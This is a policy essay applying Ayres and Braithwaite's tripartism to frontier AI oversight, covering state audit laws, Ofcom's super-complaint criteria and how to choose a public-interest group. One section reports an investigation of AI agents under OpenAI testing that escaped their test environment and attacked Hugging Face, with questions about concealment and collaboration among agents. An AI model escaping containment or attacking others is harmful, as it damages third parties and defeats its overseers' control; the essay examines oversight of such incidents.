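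The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Anyone can file a complaint, but it's hard for outsiders to know when they should. An auditor has to report what it couldn't examine and any gaps in the evidence, but the report goes to the company that hired it, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. Complaints will probably have to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation, or from the audited company, which has no reason to complain about leniency.

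### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of how outside oversight works in practice is an investigation that no law required. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

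#### How OpenAI chose the investigators

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the incident, and they reached an agreement on July 29. The day before, METR had published its own ideas about how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes METR's work as a third-party assessment of the models' behavior that also informed OpenAI's own analysis. OpenAI separately engaged the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

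Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the work described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt worked under contract to METR. News reports described two independent research firms, but the firms worked as one team under one set of terms and wrote one report. Redwood's participation therefore doesn't add the protection that a separate second guardian would.

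#### Time and access

The team spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. After METR questioned in its first draft how OpenAI had put the data together, OpenAI invited the team back on August 5 and 6. METR noted in its second draft that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back on August 15 and 16 and gave it a much fuller set.

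The extra visits gave the team much more evidence. For the first two, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR says it substantially revised its report after each return. If the team had published after the two days originally planned, its conclusions would have depended on about a fifth of the transcripts, all chosen by the company under investigation.

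The team also tested whether the final data was complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This was a sensible check that any group with access to a developer's records could copy, but it can't reveal messages missing from the collection, which OpenAI also supplied. To judge whether the collection was complete, METR relied largely on OpenAI's own estimate, which fitted what METR had seen but which it hadn't investigated carefully.

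The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had shut down and made inaccessible to its own researchers too.

#### Whether money changed hands

METR took no payment, which is its standard policy for such work. It did accept free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The credits were hardly a fee, since they went into the investigation, but few public-interest groups could have afforded to buy that many for six days' work.

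OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the evidence and the main tool for reading it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators used the credits to have an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the reading. They could work through the final data only because OpenAI had raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. METR warns that the model often made mistakes, that some probably remain in the report, and that the model's biases likely influenced the investigators' impressions.

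#### What the investigators could ask and publish

The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had encouraged the bad behavior. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, although it had said publicly that related behavior began in May and that the agents kept compromising its own systems after July 13.

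Everything else was outside the team's scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how far the break-in went, whether OpenAI had investigated properly, and whether its planned fixes would work. The team also didn't examine how training had produced the behavior or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, though METR had included both questions in its own proposal for such investigations. A public-interest group deciding whether to challenge OpenAI would most want to know about the safeguards and the fixes.

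OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also put a notice at the top of the report stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The notice is a useful safeguard because a company that wanted to hide something important would have had to let the investigators disclose that something was missing, or break with them in public.

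METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR was trying to protect future investigations rather than OpenAI's profits, so this isn't quite capture, but either motive could lead to the same edit to a particular sentence. An investigator with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

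#### Was it independent?

OpenAI called the work an independent investigation. A LessWrong forum commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing outside scrutiny. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies wouldn't agree to this, the commenter wanted a law requiring them to grant it after serious incidents.

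METR was much happier with the arrangement, praising OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and calling the exercise an excellent precedent. It also wants future investigators to have more access than it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

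The report deserves a good deal of trust on the questions it answers, because the investigators tested the data, got more of it when they complained, and were candid about the limits. But it can't support any claim that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI also agreed to more visits voluntarily, and another company might refuse.

The publication terms weren't unusual for voluntary work of this kind. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* records that earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. There too, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which unpublished evidence became public.

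Illinois's new law and California's two laws don't provide for a separate outside investigation after a serious incident. Illinois will make developers report certain serious incidents within 72 hours, but its outside audits are annual compliance checks.

### Which of the three powers outsiders hold

Outsiders have gained some access to information, the first power that tripartism gives a public-interest group. Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to it from 2028, and METR had considerable access by invitation. But tripartism would share the information with a group's whole membership, whereas an Illinois auditor has no members and must keep what it learns confidential if the developer insists. The people the law is supposed to protect will see a redacted report that the developer publishes.

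None of these arrangements includes an outsider in negotiations between the state and a developer. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois bill, for example, developers must send the state a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose, of the risks from using their own models internally. A developer might propose once a year, and a busy agency might agree. A public-interest group involved in the negotiations could object, but the text doesn't provide for one. California's working groups will bring some outsiders together with the state, but they will discuss criteria for evaluators, not what to do about a particular developer.

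None of these outsiders can enforce the rules either. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the Senate's text rules out private lawsuits under the Act. The Act leaves existing remedies alone, so people may still be able to sue under other laws, but usually only after an AI model has harmed them. A group with standing could sue over a missed safety test before anyone got hurt.

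A legislature that wanted to try tripartism could build on the Illinois law and keep its auditors. It could let a public-interest group read the full audit report under the confidentiality rules that already bind the auditor, include the group when the state and a developer discuss how to respond to the findings, and let it sue if the attorney general doesn't. Developers would object most to sharing the full report, and reasonably, since a large membership can't keep a security secret. Restricting the report to a few representatives would address that objection but make it harder for the other members to tell whether those representatives still represented their interests.

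## Deciding which groups may hold the seat

Governments must decide which groups may apply before they can choose a public-interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite tell them to go "arena-by-arena", taking one field of regulation at a time, and find the group best able to contest the interest that a particular statute protects. They refuse to settle eligibility by defining the public interest, which they think citizens of a democracy should argue about.

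They prefer the word "contest" to "represent" because a group can fight for the people a law protects, even though hardly any group can honestly claim to speak for all of them. A union doesn't represent every visitor who might get hurt in a factory, but it will notice when an inspector leaves a dangerous machine running.

Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most laws restricting business have a natural candidate for the seat, because such laws rarely pass unless some group pushes for them. A selector could therefore start with the groups that campaigned for the statute. Tax law is an exception, since the state wants it for its own purposes, and the best candidate they suggest is a campaign such as Citizens for Tax Justice. Other arenas have too many candidates. For a committee that sets conditions on brothel licences, they suggest the women's movement, the church or a prostitutes' union. These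 groups would want very different things, so the selector would have to decide what the law is for before choosing.

For AI, the selector should consider whether a group's work fits what the statute covers, rather than whether it relates to AI in general. The Illinois law deals with catastrophic harm from the most capable models. A group that protects musicians' copyright would have a weak claim to a seat under that law, however much it knew about AI, but it might be the obvious choice under a copyright statute.

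### Groups with something to gain

Ayres and Braithwaite expect most eligible groups to have private interests. They suggest that the trade association of car-rental firms could enforce a law on the quality of new cars, and that flour millers could challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high. They agree with the legal scholar Errol Meidinger that no objective standard separates public interests from private ones. Self-interested groups also have practical advantages. Unlike most car buyers, a car-rental firm buys many cars, knows which ones break down and can afford a lawyer.

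A private group's interests usually match only part of a statute's purpose. A rental firm that sells its cars after two years has little reason to care about rust that appears in year ten. Flour millers would fight for cheap wheat but might keep the savings instead of passing them on to people who buy bread. Ayres and Braithwaite mention that Australian car workers' unions joined the manufacturers to win high tariffs at consumers' expense. A union that would be an excellent choice to police safety on the assembly line could therefore be a terrible choice to police the price of cars.

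*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 article in *Critical Review*, makes the broader objection that Ayres and Braithwaite don't take seriously enough the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite partly answer this in their book. They consider it shallow to treat interest groups as simply using regulation for private gain, because groups have to defend their demands to agencies and courts in terms of the public good.

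That reply works better for the arguments a group makes than for the violations it ignores. A rental association that sued over faulty engines but never over rust would leave part of the law unenforced, even if its arguments in court were good. A selector can check for this problem in advance by asking, for each duty in the statute, whether the group would have a reason to enforce it.

Companies that build products on a frontier developer's models are the closest AI equivalent of the car-rental firms. They would quickly notice if a model became unreliable, because their own customers would complain. They have much less reason to care whether the model helps a stranger make a weapon, and they may not want to sue a supplier they depend on.

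### Groups without members

Ayres and Braithwaite accept private interests, but they would deny the seat to any group that isn't democratically constituted. They fear that a few permanent leaders would otherwise end up running the group for themselves, and contestable guardianship needs members who can vote. They also want the state to be ready to shift power from groups that are losing popular support to groups that are gaining it.

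Members also help a group get its agreements accepted, an argument Ayres and Braithwaite take from European political scientists. When a union and an industry association reach an agreement, the union can persuade workers to accept it and the association can persuade employers, each with its own arguments. A group without members can't win anyone's acceptance this way, so opponents of the agreement will probably keep fighting it.

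This requirement is difficult to apply to AI because many of the nonprofits that understand frontier models best are research organisations with a board, staff and donors, but no members. If the director of one became too friendly with a developer, the staff could resign and the donors could stop giving, but the people the law protects would have no vote. Yet applying the requirement literally would exclude many of the groups that can interpret a developer's test results, and leave membership organisations that may not employ anyone who can.

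Internal democracy also doesn't guarantee that a group serves the people it is meant to represent. The car-rental association might hold scrupulous elections, but only rental firms would vote in them, so its leaders would serve car buyers only as far as the buyers' interests matched those of the rental firms.

The legal scholar Mark Seidenfeld sets a stricter condition in *Empowering stakeholders; limits on collaboration as the basis for flexible regulation*. He supports experiments in which firms, agencies and public-interest groups regulate together, but only where the representatives are accountable to the people they represent. An elected board of rental firms would struggle to meet that standard for car buyers, and so would a research nonprofit for the public.

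Seidenfeld is sceptical of such collaboration in general. He examined three American versions: negotiated rulemaking, lawsuits in which citizens seek penalties for breaches, and an Environmental Protection Agency programme called Project XL. He found overwhelming praise for all three, but concluded that none was truly collaborative. He thinks collaboration needs local issues, a community of groups willing to cooperate, and mainstream beneficiaries who can exclude fringe groups with their own reasons to wreck the process.

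Frontier AI fails the locality condition, because a model's users and potential victims can live anywhere. It comes closer to meeting the community condition, since there are few developers and the same people could deal with each other for years. Excluding the fringe would be the hardest condition to apply fairly, because people disagree about which risks from AI are serious. Someone would have to decide which opinions were mainstream, and a developer would be glad to see its toughest critics left out. A selector could avoid much of this problem by judging conduct instead of opinions, for example by asking whether a group has broken confidentiality agreements or brought lawsuits that judges dismissed as baseless.

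Seidenfeld also wants every significantly affected interest to have a representative, which is impossible with one seat. Ayres and Braithwaite could answer that he is writing partly about how to make rules, whereas they would use a single group only to enforce existing ones. This is a good answer for a pollution limit written into law, but a weaker one for a safety framework that the developer writes and can revise, because a group that negotiates over whether a danger threshold is too high is helping to write the rules.

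Hong and You (2018), in *Limits of regulatory responsiveness*, are more favourable to tripartism and recommend it as a remedy for capture. They criticise scholars for usually asking whether a regulator responds well to firms, because a democratic regulator should respond to the people. They set two conditions for this, comprehensiveness and proactiveness, drawn from the sociologist Philip Selznick. If these words have their ordinary meanings, whoever selects the group would have to consider everyone with a stake, including people who haven't yet organised or complained. A single group chosen from the applicants is unlikely to satisfy either condition.

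Hong and You propose overlapping networks of groups held together by indirect reciprocity, in which people respond to how someone has treated others, not only to how she has treated them personally. For instance, if a consumer group betrayed its supporters, environmental groups might stop working with it. This pressure could discipline a research nonprofit that has no members. But other groups would have to know what the nonprofit had agreed to, and the need to protect a developer's secrets would often prevent that.

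The most practical response is probably to separate accountability from expertise. A membership organisation could hold the seat and hire a research nonprofit to advise it, much as a union hires a chemist. Members could replace their leaders, who could replace the experts. But leaders who can't check technical advice may simply follow it, which would leave the experts making the organisation's decisions.

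### How the UK decides who may make a super-complaint

In the UK, an organisation must pass an eligibility test to bring a super-complaint about online platforms. A super-complaint is a formal complaint to Ofcom, the communications and online safety regulator, about a serious risk to users, the public or freedom of expression. Ofcom normally has 30 days to decide whether the organisation is eligible and another 90 to respond. It must publish a summary of its response with reasons.

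An organisation that makes a super-complaint can make Ofcom answer, but it gets none of the three powers that tripartism would give it.

*The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) set four criteria that an organisation must meet in full. Ofcom consulted on how it would apply them and received sixteen responses, twelve of them from civil society. The table lists the criteria with the objections and replies in Ofcom's *Statement* (2026).

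| What the organisation must show | What counts as evidence | Whom it might wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| It represents users, the public or a particular group of either | Advising people, campaigning for them or researching their experiences | Charities that mainly provide services, though Ofcom says they can qualify |
| Its composition, governance and accountability make it independent of platforms | An explanation of its arrangements; platform funding or a platform's representative in its governance doesn't disqualify it | Groups that have worked with platforms, though Ofcom says this alone is no bar |
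| It routinely makes a significant expert contribution to public discussion of online safety | Proof of expertise and of its contributions; content it posts on user-to-user services doesn't count | New groups, and groups that know the victims but haven't worked on online safety |
| Ofcom can rely on it to have due regard to Ofcom's guidance on super-complaints | The regulations don't ask for any particular evidence | Possibly groups with a history of defying the regulator |

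The super-complaint regulations don't require a group to have members or hold elections, so a research nonprofit that Ayres and Braithwaite would reject could qualify. This leniency makes sense for super-complaints because Ofcom decides what to do about each one. An unrepresentative group can waste Ofcom's time but can't force a platform to do anything. A group that could sue a developer and read its confidential test results could do more harm, so whoever selects it would have reason to set stricter requirements.

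The most persuasive objection was to the expertise criterion. The consumer organisation Which? gave the example of a group for older people that discovers an online service is harming them. The group may know more about that harm than anyone, but it may not qualify if it has never published anything about online safety. Ofcom replied that an organisation without such a record may try to explain how it meets the criterion, but that Ofcom can't waive a legal requirement. Such a group can still raise its concern informally. In its submission, Which? (2025) said Ofcom had interpreted the regulations too restrictively in many places. Other respondents wanted the law to be stricter, for instance by requiring peer-reviewed research.

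Respondents also disagreed about joint complaints. Several organisations can complain together, but Ofcom has to assess only the lead organisation. The Antisemitism Policy Trust wanted Ofcom to vet the others too, and the Middle Tech Coalition, an industry group, warned that less suitable organisations could take part by joining an eligible one. This risk is small for a complaint, but greater in tripartism, where an unvetted partner might read a developer's secrets.

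Ofcom doesn't keep a permanent list of eligible organisations. If an organisation that has already qualified complains again within five years, it can usually just confirm that it still represents the same people and stays independent in the same way, but it must prove its expertise again. Ofcom then has 15 days to decide whether it is eligible. A selector could do the same for AI, where knowledge goes out of date faster than an organisation's constitution.

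Nobody knows yet how the test works in practice, so the objections in the table are still predictions. *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom's reply of July 16, shows that the regulator had received no super-complaints since the scheme began on January 1. It had therefore neither admitted nor refused any group. The criteria may have discouraged groups from trying, but Ofcom had published its final guidance only in February, and a well-evidenced complaint takes time to prepare.

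### A draft test for a frontier AI seat

The UK criteria are a reasonable starting point for AI, but they need a stronger accountability requirement and a new secrecy requirement. Super-complaints don't need a secrecy requirement because the organisation brings information to the regulator instead of receiving it.

| Requirement | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| Statutory interest | Governing documents and past work that match the harm the statute is meant to prevent |
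| Independence | A public list of funders, a declaration of leaders' investments and past jobs, and a rule that people with conflicts stand aside |
| Competence | A trial review of an old safety report in which the group finds the gaps, and enough money to hire a lawyer |
| Accountability | The names of the people who can remove the group's representative, and a way for them to learn what she has done |
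| Ability to protect secrets | Named readers who accept the same confidentiality rules as an auditor, and a clean record with confidential material |

#### Statutory interest

Requiring a group to have worked on the statute's subject would exclude the group for older people that Which? had in mind. A selector could accept a record of defending the people at risk in place of a record on AI.

The selector also has to decide what to do with a group that wants more than the law requires. Ayres and Braithwaite think such a group is usually helpful, because the firm will be asking for less than the law requires. Suppose the law requires ten weeks of testing and a developer offers six. If the regulator and the developer split the difference, they settle on eight. If a group with equal influence joins them and asks for fourteen, the average of the three positions is ten weeks, as the law requires.

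The group would have to ask for more than twenty weeks before the average was further from the law than it was without the group. That is, its demand would have to exceed the legal standard by more than two and a half times the developer's shortfall. Ayres and Braithwaite put the limit at twice the shortfall but don't show how they calculated it. Real negotiations don't produce neat averages, but the example shows why a selector shouldn't reject a group merely for wanting a stricter law.

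#### Independence

A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer or taken its money would exclude many of the people who know how developers operate, as well as small groups that once accepted a grant. In the UK consultation, Reset Tech, a civil society organisation, warned that strict independence rules could shut out credible groups that had worked with platforms.

The UK's approach, by contrast, is too lenient for a group with the right to sue. A developer that was paying the group could threaten to stop whenever a lawsuit seemed likely. A selector could forbid current payments and jobs from the developer and require the group to disclose past ones. The same rule should apply to money from the developer's rivals, who might welcome a lawsuit whether or not it had merit.

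#### Competence

Some evidence suggests that civil society groups can handle technical arguments about AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments sent to American federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI, using language models to find and help classify the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from civil society, universities and government cited significantly more research and legal sources than those from businesses.

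This citation count is weak evidence of whether a group could find a flaw in a developer's test. Groups can also cite themselves, and a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. A selector should therefore watch a group review a real report before relying on the length of its bibliography.

Technical tests tend to exclude people who know a problem from experience. Tran and colleagues removed PDF submissions shorter than two pages because these rarely contained much substance. About 80 percent of the removed submissions came from individuals. The filter was sensible for a study of citations, but a selector who used it could miss useful knowledge. Ayres and Braithwaite quote the bedridden president of a nursing home's residents' council: "A lot of things you have to live it in order to see it." Residents know whether the food arrives cold, which an inspector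 who comes once a year may not. A group of people whom AI models have harmed could pass the trial review if the selector let it bring hired experts.

A group must also be willing to stand up to the firm, or its knowledge is useless. Joseph Rees studied American workplaces where committees of workers and managers handled safety, and found that the committees settled most problems easily. But when they disagreed, managers sometimes announced what the rules required without giving reasons, and the workers deferred to them. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude from this and other studies that weak or apathetic groups are a bigger problem than overzealous ones. A selector could ask a group for an example of a time it held its position against a company or an agency.

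#### Accountability

If the selector insisted on elections, it would exclude research nonprofits and groups that defend people who can't easily organise, such as young children. The selector could admit these groups if an outside council, perhaps of membership organisations, could dismiss the representative. The council could be small, since a few attentive insiders were enough in Braithwaite's consumer federation.

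The selector should be equally careful about groups that claim to have members, because some organisations call their donors members but never let them vote. The selector would learn more from whether a leader has ever lost an election or faced a serious opponent than from the size of the mailing list.

#### Ability to protect secrets

Volunteer groups without secure offices would fail this requirement unless they read documents on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to. Groups that promise their members complete openness would also fail, so the requirement departs from the original form of tripartism.

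The representative could still tell members which breaches she raised, what the developer agreed to and whether she threatened to sue, without revealing the technical details. Members could then judge her work. The developer shouldn't decide whether a group can be trusted with its secrets, because it could use that power to reject any group it feared.

#### Applying the whole test

Every requirement will turn away some suitable groups. If each of the five wrongly excluded one in five, and the mistakes were independent, only about a third of suitable groups would pass them all. A small pool makes it harder to replace a group that becomes too lenient with the developer, and easier for the developer to know which groups to befriend. Letting groups apply jointly would help, because a membership organisation could supply the accountability and a research nonprofit could supply the competence.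 The selector would need to vet every partner that would see secrets or share in decisions, which Ofcom doesn't have to do for joint complaints.

Who applies the test also matters. Ofcom decides whether an organisation is eligible to complain to it, and usually publishes the outcome. In tripartism, a captured regulator would have an incentive to find that its most determined critic had failed on competence or secrecy. If the regulator selects the group, rejected groups should get written reasons and a right of appeal to someone else.

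## Choosing the most committed group

When several groups are eligible, Ayres and Braithwaite's chapter on tripartism asks for the one "best able to contest" the public interest in a statute. This differs slightly from an obvious rule, which is to choose the group that cares most about the harm and is least likely to sell out. A devoted group that couldn't understand a safety report would fail Ayres and Braithwaite's standard.

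Still, their model of capture supports the commitment rule, because if there is one group that nobody can buy, whatever the firm spends on the others is wasted. With a single seat there are no other groups, but the selector could look for one that can't be bought and give it the seat. Any money the firm had spent on capturing the regulator would then be wasted, because the group could still sue.

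Such a group is hard to recognise. Suppose that one group in ten cannot be bought, and that nine in ten of those groups show some sign of commitment, such as having refused a company's money, but that three in ten ordinary groups show it too. A group with that sign has only a 25 percent chance of being one that cannot be bought. Two such signs raise the chance to 50 percent and three raise it to 75 percent, provided that ordinary groups show each sign independently. On these invented numbers, a selector needs three signs to beat the 65 percent chance that ten randomly chosen groups include at least one that cannot be bought. In practice, the signs are unlikely to be independent, because a group that has learned to fake one will probably fake the others.

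### Signs of commitment and how to fake them

The most useful sign of commitment is the time and money a group spent on its work before anyone offered it a seat. A group that spent two years and most of its savings on a lawsuit probably cared about the result. But a donor, possibly a rival of the firm, may have paid for the lawsuit. New groups may also start working hard as soon as the selector announces the seat. The selector should therefore ignore recent work and ask who paid for the earlier work.

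Refusing money is easier to fake. A friendly firm can make an offer just so the group can refuse it, or a group can publicly turn down a small grant and quietly accept something else. METR disclosed the free credits it accepted from OpenAI in place of a fee, but a less scrupulous group might mention only the refusal. A refusal is also stronger evidence of commitment from a group that is short of money than from one with a large endowment.

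Persistence after defeat is the hardest of these signs to fake because it takes years. But a group may also persist because its supporters enjoy the fight. Ayres and Braithwaite describe groups that take satisfaction in the passing of a new law, even though someone finds ten years later that the government has never enforced it. A selector could look for a group that kept checking whether the government enforced a law after it passed, which would be evidence that the group cared about the result.

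Long involvement can also make a group easier to work with. A lawyer for a public-interest group told Errol Meidinger, who studied air-pollution regulation, that people in the field needed to know whom they were dealing with and whether they could rely on what they were told. The lawyer had worked in the field for a long time and planned to stay. Someone who expects to keep dealing with the same firm for years has a good reason not to attack it unfairly.

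### Choosing by stake

Because commitment is hard to measure, a selector might instead measure how much each candidate stands to lose. American courts do something similar when investors sue a company for fraud in a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the court presumes that the investor with the largest financial interest should lead the case. The reasoning is that someone who lost $50 million will supervise the lawyers more closely than someone who lost $500. Other investors can overturn the presumption by proving that the presumed leader wouldn't protect them fairly.

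The rule makes sense for investors because their losses are in dollars, and a settlement divided in proportion to losses gives the leader more only if everyone else gets more too. But in safety law, nobody can add up the losses from an AI model that hasn't hurt anyone yet, and the fines go to the state.

A selector who looked for the largest measurable stake would often choose a business. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Ross Cheit's examples from American standard-setting, where insurers pushed for tough standards to limit their losses, and sellers of safety equipment had an obvious interest in safety. A company that insured a frontier developer against lawsuits would watch closely for the harms its policy covered but have little reason to worry about the rest. A company that sold safety tests would want developers to buy more of them, whether or not they were needed.

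The size of a candidate's stake is a reasonable guide to whether it will pay attention, but a poor guide to whether it will hold out against the firm. If the candidate's interest is financial, the firm knows roughly how much it would have to offer. Even in securities cases, an investor that still owns shares in the company bears part of any settlement the company pays. Larger settlements in cases led by big investors wouldn't prove that the rule works, because big investors can choose to lead only the strongest cases.

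### Why committed groups may become zealous

Choosing the most committed group increases the danger of zeal, because a group that nobody can buy may also attack firms that cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite have evidence that regulators are mostly gentle with firms, but they admit they have no such evidence about public-interest groups, which may attract combative people.

They attribute zeal partly to how activists see themselves. An activist who sees herself as a knight on a white charger may not want to negotiate the date of a safety test. Australian Labor politicians complained to each other that public-interest groups preferred a "warm inner glow" to getting results.

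Members and donors can reward this behavior. A union leader may win more votes by losing a dramatic fight with an employer than by quietly negotiating a decent settlement. An environmental group that built its reputation on conflict may lose members and donations if it becomes conciliatory. A leader who is using the group to start a career in party politics may have the same incentive to fight.

Ayres and Braithwaite connect these incentives to the political scientist Murray Edelman's theory that large, scattered groups, such as consumers, tend to get symbolic rewards from politics, while small, concentrated groups, such as an industry's firms, tend to get tangible ones. Firms can keep fighting until they get what they want, but consumers usually can't. The leader of a consumer group may therefore have only symbolic victories to show her members, and a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

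Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that exclusion causes much of the zeal, and that a group with real power would behave better. The political scientist Joel Rogers similarly argued that people who insist on their legal rights at everyone's expense do so out of weakness, because they "have nothing else to stand on". A weak group may also grab what it can now because it doubts that it will exist in a few years.

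Exclusion can also lead a sensible group to attack. Suppose a firm and an agency agree on a pollution plan, and the firm buys the equipment. An environmental group that was left out of the talks then learns of the plan and protests. The agency gives in and makes the firm adopt the group's preferred solution as well, so the firm pays twice for cooperating. If the group had been at the original meeting, it might have objected before the firm spent anything.

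Ayres and Braithwaite cite the Australian Council of Trade Unions and the Swedish Trade Union Confederation as evidence that power makes groups more moderate. Both were powerful and generally chose cooperation over short-term victories. One of the two authors had watched the Australian union leaders deal with business and government on an economic council for four years. These are useful examples, but governments may also have given those unions influence because they were already moderate. The unions also answered to millions of workers, whereas a small group of AI activists might not have to answer to anyone.

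Ayres and Braithwaite expect members to remove zealots once they can see what cooperation has achieved, so their remedy also depends on openness. If a frontier developer's test results are secret, members will hear about a lawsuit but may never learn that their representative persuaded the developer to fix a dangerous flaw.

### Why a group with no information attacks

Ayres and Braithwaite support their reply by pointing out that a group with no information does best by always attacking. The table shows such a group's average payoff under three beliefs about the firm, using the capture model's payoffs: 8 for attacking an honest firm, 6 for sparing an honest firm, 5 for attacking a cheat and 0 for sparing a cheat.

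| Group's estimate that the firm is honest | Attack | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 50 percent | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 90 percent | 7.7 | 5.4 |

If *p* is the group's estimate of the probability that the firm is honest, attacking is worth 5 + 3*p* to the group and leaving the firm alone is worth 6*p*. Attacking is worth more for every *p* from 0 to 1.

This proves less than it seems to, because even a fully informed group would attack an honest firm in a single encounter. It would get 8 for attacking instead of 6. Information helps only if the group expects to deal with honest firms again or gives their interests some weight.

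A group with a capture weight of 0.4 is within the range that makes a good guardian. If it knows what firms did, it attacks only those that cheated, but if it doesn't know, it attacks whenever it thinks a firm is less than 60 percent likely to be honest. Better information would protect some honest firms from attack by this group, but it wouldn't restrain a group that gave the firm's interests no weight and didn't care about future dealings.

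Ignorance also changes how the firm behaves. Suppose a fair-minded group attacks when it thinks the firm has cheated, but is wrong equally often about honest and dishonest firms. If the group never made mistakes, the firm's payoff would be 6 for cooperating and 5 for cheating. Once the group is wrong more than one time in nine, the firm does better by cheating, because the group attacks honest firms and spares dishonest ones too often. That is a demanding standard for anyone interpreting tests of an AI model's dangerous capabilities. A group that can't be bought and has no desire to harass anyone could still make cheating more profitable than compliance by misreading the evidence.

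### Evidence on zeal and weakness

The main evidence that groups make enforcement worse comes from a 1991 study by John Scholz. He compared how well the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency, prevented injuries in 34 states. Ayres and Braithwaite report that enforcement worked better where the agency was firm with the worst employers and cooperated with the rest, and less well where labor was more involved.

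Scholz measured labor's involvement by the number of complaints OSHA received per worker. Ayres and Braithwaite make two good objections to this measure. Poor enforcement could cause complaints, since workers in a dangerous factory have more to complain about, and filing a complaint is very different from taking part in negotiations.

Scholz suggested that unions without a regular say demand strict enforcement because they treat each complaint as a one-off chance to win something. This fits the theory that exclusion causes zeal, but complaint counts can't test that theory because they don't separate unions that took part in negotiations from unions that were shut out.

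Joseph Rees's 1988 study of workplace safety committees is more encouraging about cooperation. The committees were part of an OSHA programme. Its designers estimated that enforcing OSHA's rules could prevent only 40 to 60 percent of the injuries that kept people off work. The committees could also deal with the hazards behind the remaining injuries.

In serious disagreements, managers refused to make any change unless the workers could show that a rule required it. Either side could ask OSHA to decide what the rule meant, but the committees rarely needed to. Ayres and Braithwaite count this as a saving, because disputes with inspectors are expensive. The rarity of these requests could also be a bad sign, because some workers deferred to their managers. One worker said a superintendent on his committee thought he would weaken his own position by explaining his decisions.

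W. G. Carson and Cathy Henenberg, who studied workplace safety law in Australia, also found more weakness than zeal. Ayres and Braithwaite cite them and concede that most elected safety representatives probably wouldn't start enforcement action against their own employer. Ayres and Braithwaite think salaried lawyers would probably have to do it, but they give no figures for how often representatives acted.

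These findings give a selector good reason to insist on some commitment, but they are much weaker evidence that the most committed group would be safe to choose. Rees, Carson and Henenberg studied ordinary workers who had to keep working for the company they might challenge. An outside AI group doesn't depend on the developer for its wages, and the commitment rule is designed to select an unusual group.

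Public-interest groups concerned with AI may also be weak now. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that companies and governments have withdrawn from setting the agenda with civil society, leaving its advocates isolated and much less effective. If exclusion causes zeal, some of these groups will look more hostile now than they would with the seat. A selector who judged them only by their public campaigns could reject a group that would have made a sensible enforcer.

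A fairer test would extend the eligibility test's trial review to several closed cases, including at least one in which the developer behaved well. A zealous group would recommend suing every time, and a weak group would accept every explanation the developer gave. A group could hide its zeal until it had the seat, but the test would at least show whether it could tell good conduct from bad.

### What commitment means for frontier AI

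The commitment rule could lead a selector to choose a group that wants to stop frontier AI development altogether. Such a group might be impossible to buy and might have made large sacrifices for its cause. But it may regard the release of a more powerful model as a defeat, even when the developer has followed its safety framework.

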